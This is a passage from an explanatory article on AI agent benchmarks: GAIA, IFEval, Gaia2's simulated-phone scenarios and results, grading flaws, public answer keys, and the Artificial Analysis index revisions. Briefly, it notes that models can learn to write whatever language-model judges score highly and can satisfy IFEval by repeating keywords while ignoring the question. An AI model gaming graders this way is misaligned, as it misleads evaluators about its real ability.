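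Partial credit would not change the top GAIA scores much, because it would affect only the questions a system misses, and the June leader missed 20 of 301. On those questions, a grader could give three-quarters of a point for a list with three of its four entries right. Credit for intermediate steps would be hard to award, since a question can be solved in different valid ways.

Cost is easier to record, and it can differ greatly between tied systems. Among six agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median number of tokens per run varied by a factor of 7.3. A buyer would want to know this, but Hu's team warns that cost differences between models in the same scaffold mostly reflect price per token and wordiness, so a cheaper right answer doesn't prove greater ability. The team therefore leaves cost out of the graded score.

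IFEval could use the idea more easily. Its constraints would be the basic check, and a reply that met all of them would then be scored on how well it answered the request. This would remove the reward for repeating keywords while ignoring the question. But answer quality has no natural unit like seconds, so a person or a model would have to judge it, and Hu's team opposes using language models as judges because a model can learn to write whatever they score highly.

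### Gaia2: a test that changes while the agent works

GAIA's official successor, Gaia2, changes the task itself. The reason, according to Hugging Face's launch announcement, *Gaia2 and ARE*, is that GAIA's easiest levels had become too easy and systems were close to solving the hardest questions. Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe the benchmark in *Gaia2*. Two of them, Grégoire Mialon and Thomas Scialom, also helped create GAIA.

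Gaia2 tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and taxis. The agent operates the apps through 101 tools, such as one for adding a calendar event. The phone comes in ten versions, each belonging to an invented person with consistent contacts, messages and appointments. Simulated time passes while the agent computes its next action, so a friend may reply or an appointment may pass before it acts.

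Annotators wrote 800 tasks, called scenarios, in five types of 160 each. Two further types reuse a smaller set of these scenarios with extra difficulties, which brings the total to 1,120. The table shows each type and three of the launch results, in per cent:

| Type | What the agent must do | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 69.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
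| Search | Combine information from several apps | 79.6 | 60.6 | 57.7 |
| Ambiguity | Ask when a request is unclear or impossible | 51.9 | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Adaptability | Change course when something happens | 40.4 | 42.1 | 17.5 |
| Time | Act at the right moment | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Noise | Cope with failing tools and irrelevant events | 35.4 | 31.2 | 20.4 |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents that control the apps | 17.9 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
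| Average | | 42.1 | 37.8 | 25.8 |

In one Time scenario, the user asks the agent to message the colleagues the user is meeting that day to find out who should order the taxi. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent must order one itself. It may read contacts and appointments any number of times, because the checking program evaluates only actions that change something. The program compares those actions with a correct sequence written by an annotator. Recipients must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the wording of a message is acceptable. The taxi order must come after the messages and close to the three-minute mark. The agent fails the scenario if it orders a second taxi.

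On 450 human-labelled runs, Gaia2's checker agreed with the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. 99% of the runs it passed were correct, but it rejected about 5% of the correct runs. If that rate held for stronger systems, a perfect agent would score only about 95%, so Gaia2 may have a ceiling similar to the one that faulty answer keys create on GAIA.

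GPT-5 scored zero on Time largely because it spent too long thinking. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the models were thinking, its score rose to 34.4%, and the score of Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The most accurate model overall could therefore be a poor choice for urgent tasks, which GAIA's single score would not show. Human annotators could solve every scenario but were slower than all the models, partly because the test interface was awkward.

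GPT-5 was still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026, with 42.1%, but Meta had submitted all 16 entries in September 2025. Gaia2 clearly separated the models of its launch year, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether it still separates the best models of late 2026.

### What the simulation fixes, and what it breaks

Gaia2 fixes several of GAIA's problems. It gives credit to an assistant that asks about an unclear request, and it tests actions such as sending a message or booking a taxi, which GAIA leaves out. Its tasks run on a simulated phone that doesn't change between test runs, so the answer keys don't go out of date when a web page changes. An agent restricted to the phone's apps also can't search the web for the answers.

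Gaia2's answers are online. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that converts agent benchmarks to a common format, counts 800 public Gaia2 scenarios, each with its correct sequence of actions. The project ran those sequences and all 800 passed, which is good evidence that every scenario is solvable. But Gaia2's leaderboard uses these public scenarios, so it lacks the protection GAIA gets from withholding 300 answers.

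Gaia2 also makes narrow tuning easier, because its creators designed the checker to supply rewards for training as well as scores. Researchers already use it this way. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) trains on 512 scenarios and tests on another 128 from the same four types. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses different invented people in its training and test scenarios, so a model cannot memorise the test appointments during training, but both sets use the same apps and tools. These are reasonable ways to compare training methods, but a higher score from such training would not show that a model had become a better assistant on a real phone.

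Grading on Gaia2 is less uniform than on GAIA. Froger and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge flexible wording, while *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* uses a much smaller Qwen model. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for training and testing agents that learn over time, found a more serious fault. Gaia2's original rules grade a turn as soon as the agent first messages the user, so an agent that sends a progress update in a single-turn Time scenario fails even if it later finishes the task on time. Every Time run in *SCLATE*'s tests failed under the original rules for this reason. Some models tested at Gaia2's launch scored above zero on Time, so the rule doesn't fail every agent, but low Time scores may partly reflect this rule rather than slowness.

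A simulation also has to leave things out. In the original version, every scenario starts from a clean copy of the phone, so a mistake in one scenario never affects the next. *No Reset* (2026) instead runs 255 of the scenarios in sequences, letting wrong calendar entries and old files carry over while keeping the tasks and grading the same. This tests a new difficulty without requiring new questions. It doesn't make the simulated people behave more like real ones, and Froger and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap between the simulation and real use.

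### Retiring a test: the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis revised its index four times between June and October 2026, so its revisions are a good record of what happens to tests that are no longer useful. In June, it dropped IFBench as saturated and replaced a telecom customer-service test with a harder banking version, which counted for 14% of the index. In September, it dropped the science test GPQA, also as saturated. It then replaced the banking test, whose weight had fallen to 5%, with AutomationBench-AA.

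AutomationBench-AA has 657 private tasks in simulated business software, covering areas such as finance, sales and customer support. An agent's score on each task is the share of objectives it completed, but breaking any guardrail (a condition that must stay true throughout) reduces that score to zero. When the test joined the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this measure but fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks. The guardrails test whether an agent keeps to its limits through a long task, which IFEval can't test because it scores single replies.

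Version 5 followed on 27 October. Artificial Analysis added one coding test and one science test, and replaced or revised three others. It removed GDPval-AA (office work), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (questions about long documents), none of which had private questions or answers. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. For assistant work, Artificial Analysis kept AutomationBench-AA and AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects with thousands of files.

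None of the new index's nine tests is devoted to following explicit instructions or mainly about finding information on the web, and agents in AA-Briefcase have no internet access. Artificial Analysis also does not list GAIA or IFEval among the extra tests it runs outside the index. The revision removes scores that no longer helped to choose between leading models, but it provides no direct replacement for tests of the two abilities that GAIA and IFEval were meant to measure.

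Retiring a benchmark also makes progress harder to follow. Hu's team examined launch reports for 57 leading models from seven labs and found that only a third of the agent results in a report could be compared with results for the same lab's previous leading model. Re-running a few old agents on a new version of a benchmark can link the old and new scores. On ALE-Bench, three such agents linked an older half of the test to a harder new half to within 1 to 3 points, almost as well as re-running every old model. This would be accurate enough to follow GAIA's rise from 15% to 93%, but not to compare its top scorers.

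Changing the tests can also change how large the gap between models appears. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index, and is 12 points behind on version 5. The old tests may have been too easy to show the full difference, or open-weight developers may have tuned their models to the old public tests more closely than others did. The index scores alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

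Reviewing the new index in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means making changes and keeping those that improve a score. It is expensive, but labs know how to do it, whereas there is no similarly clear method for designing a meaningful test of the most advanced models. Lambert also doubts that users can learn much from small score differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with very close benchmark scores. Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that the models differed in how they behaved in use, especially during long tasks.

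A combined index still requires someone to decide how much each ability counts. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that reducing the gap between open and closed models to one number hides which abilities account for it. A first-place ranking hides this too. Version 5 gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge 25% each, which puts Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Astra is stronger on both science tests, so giving science half the weight would probably put Astra first.
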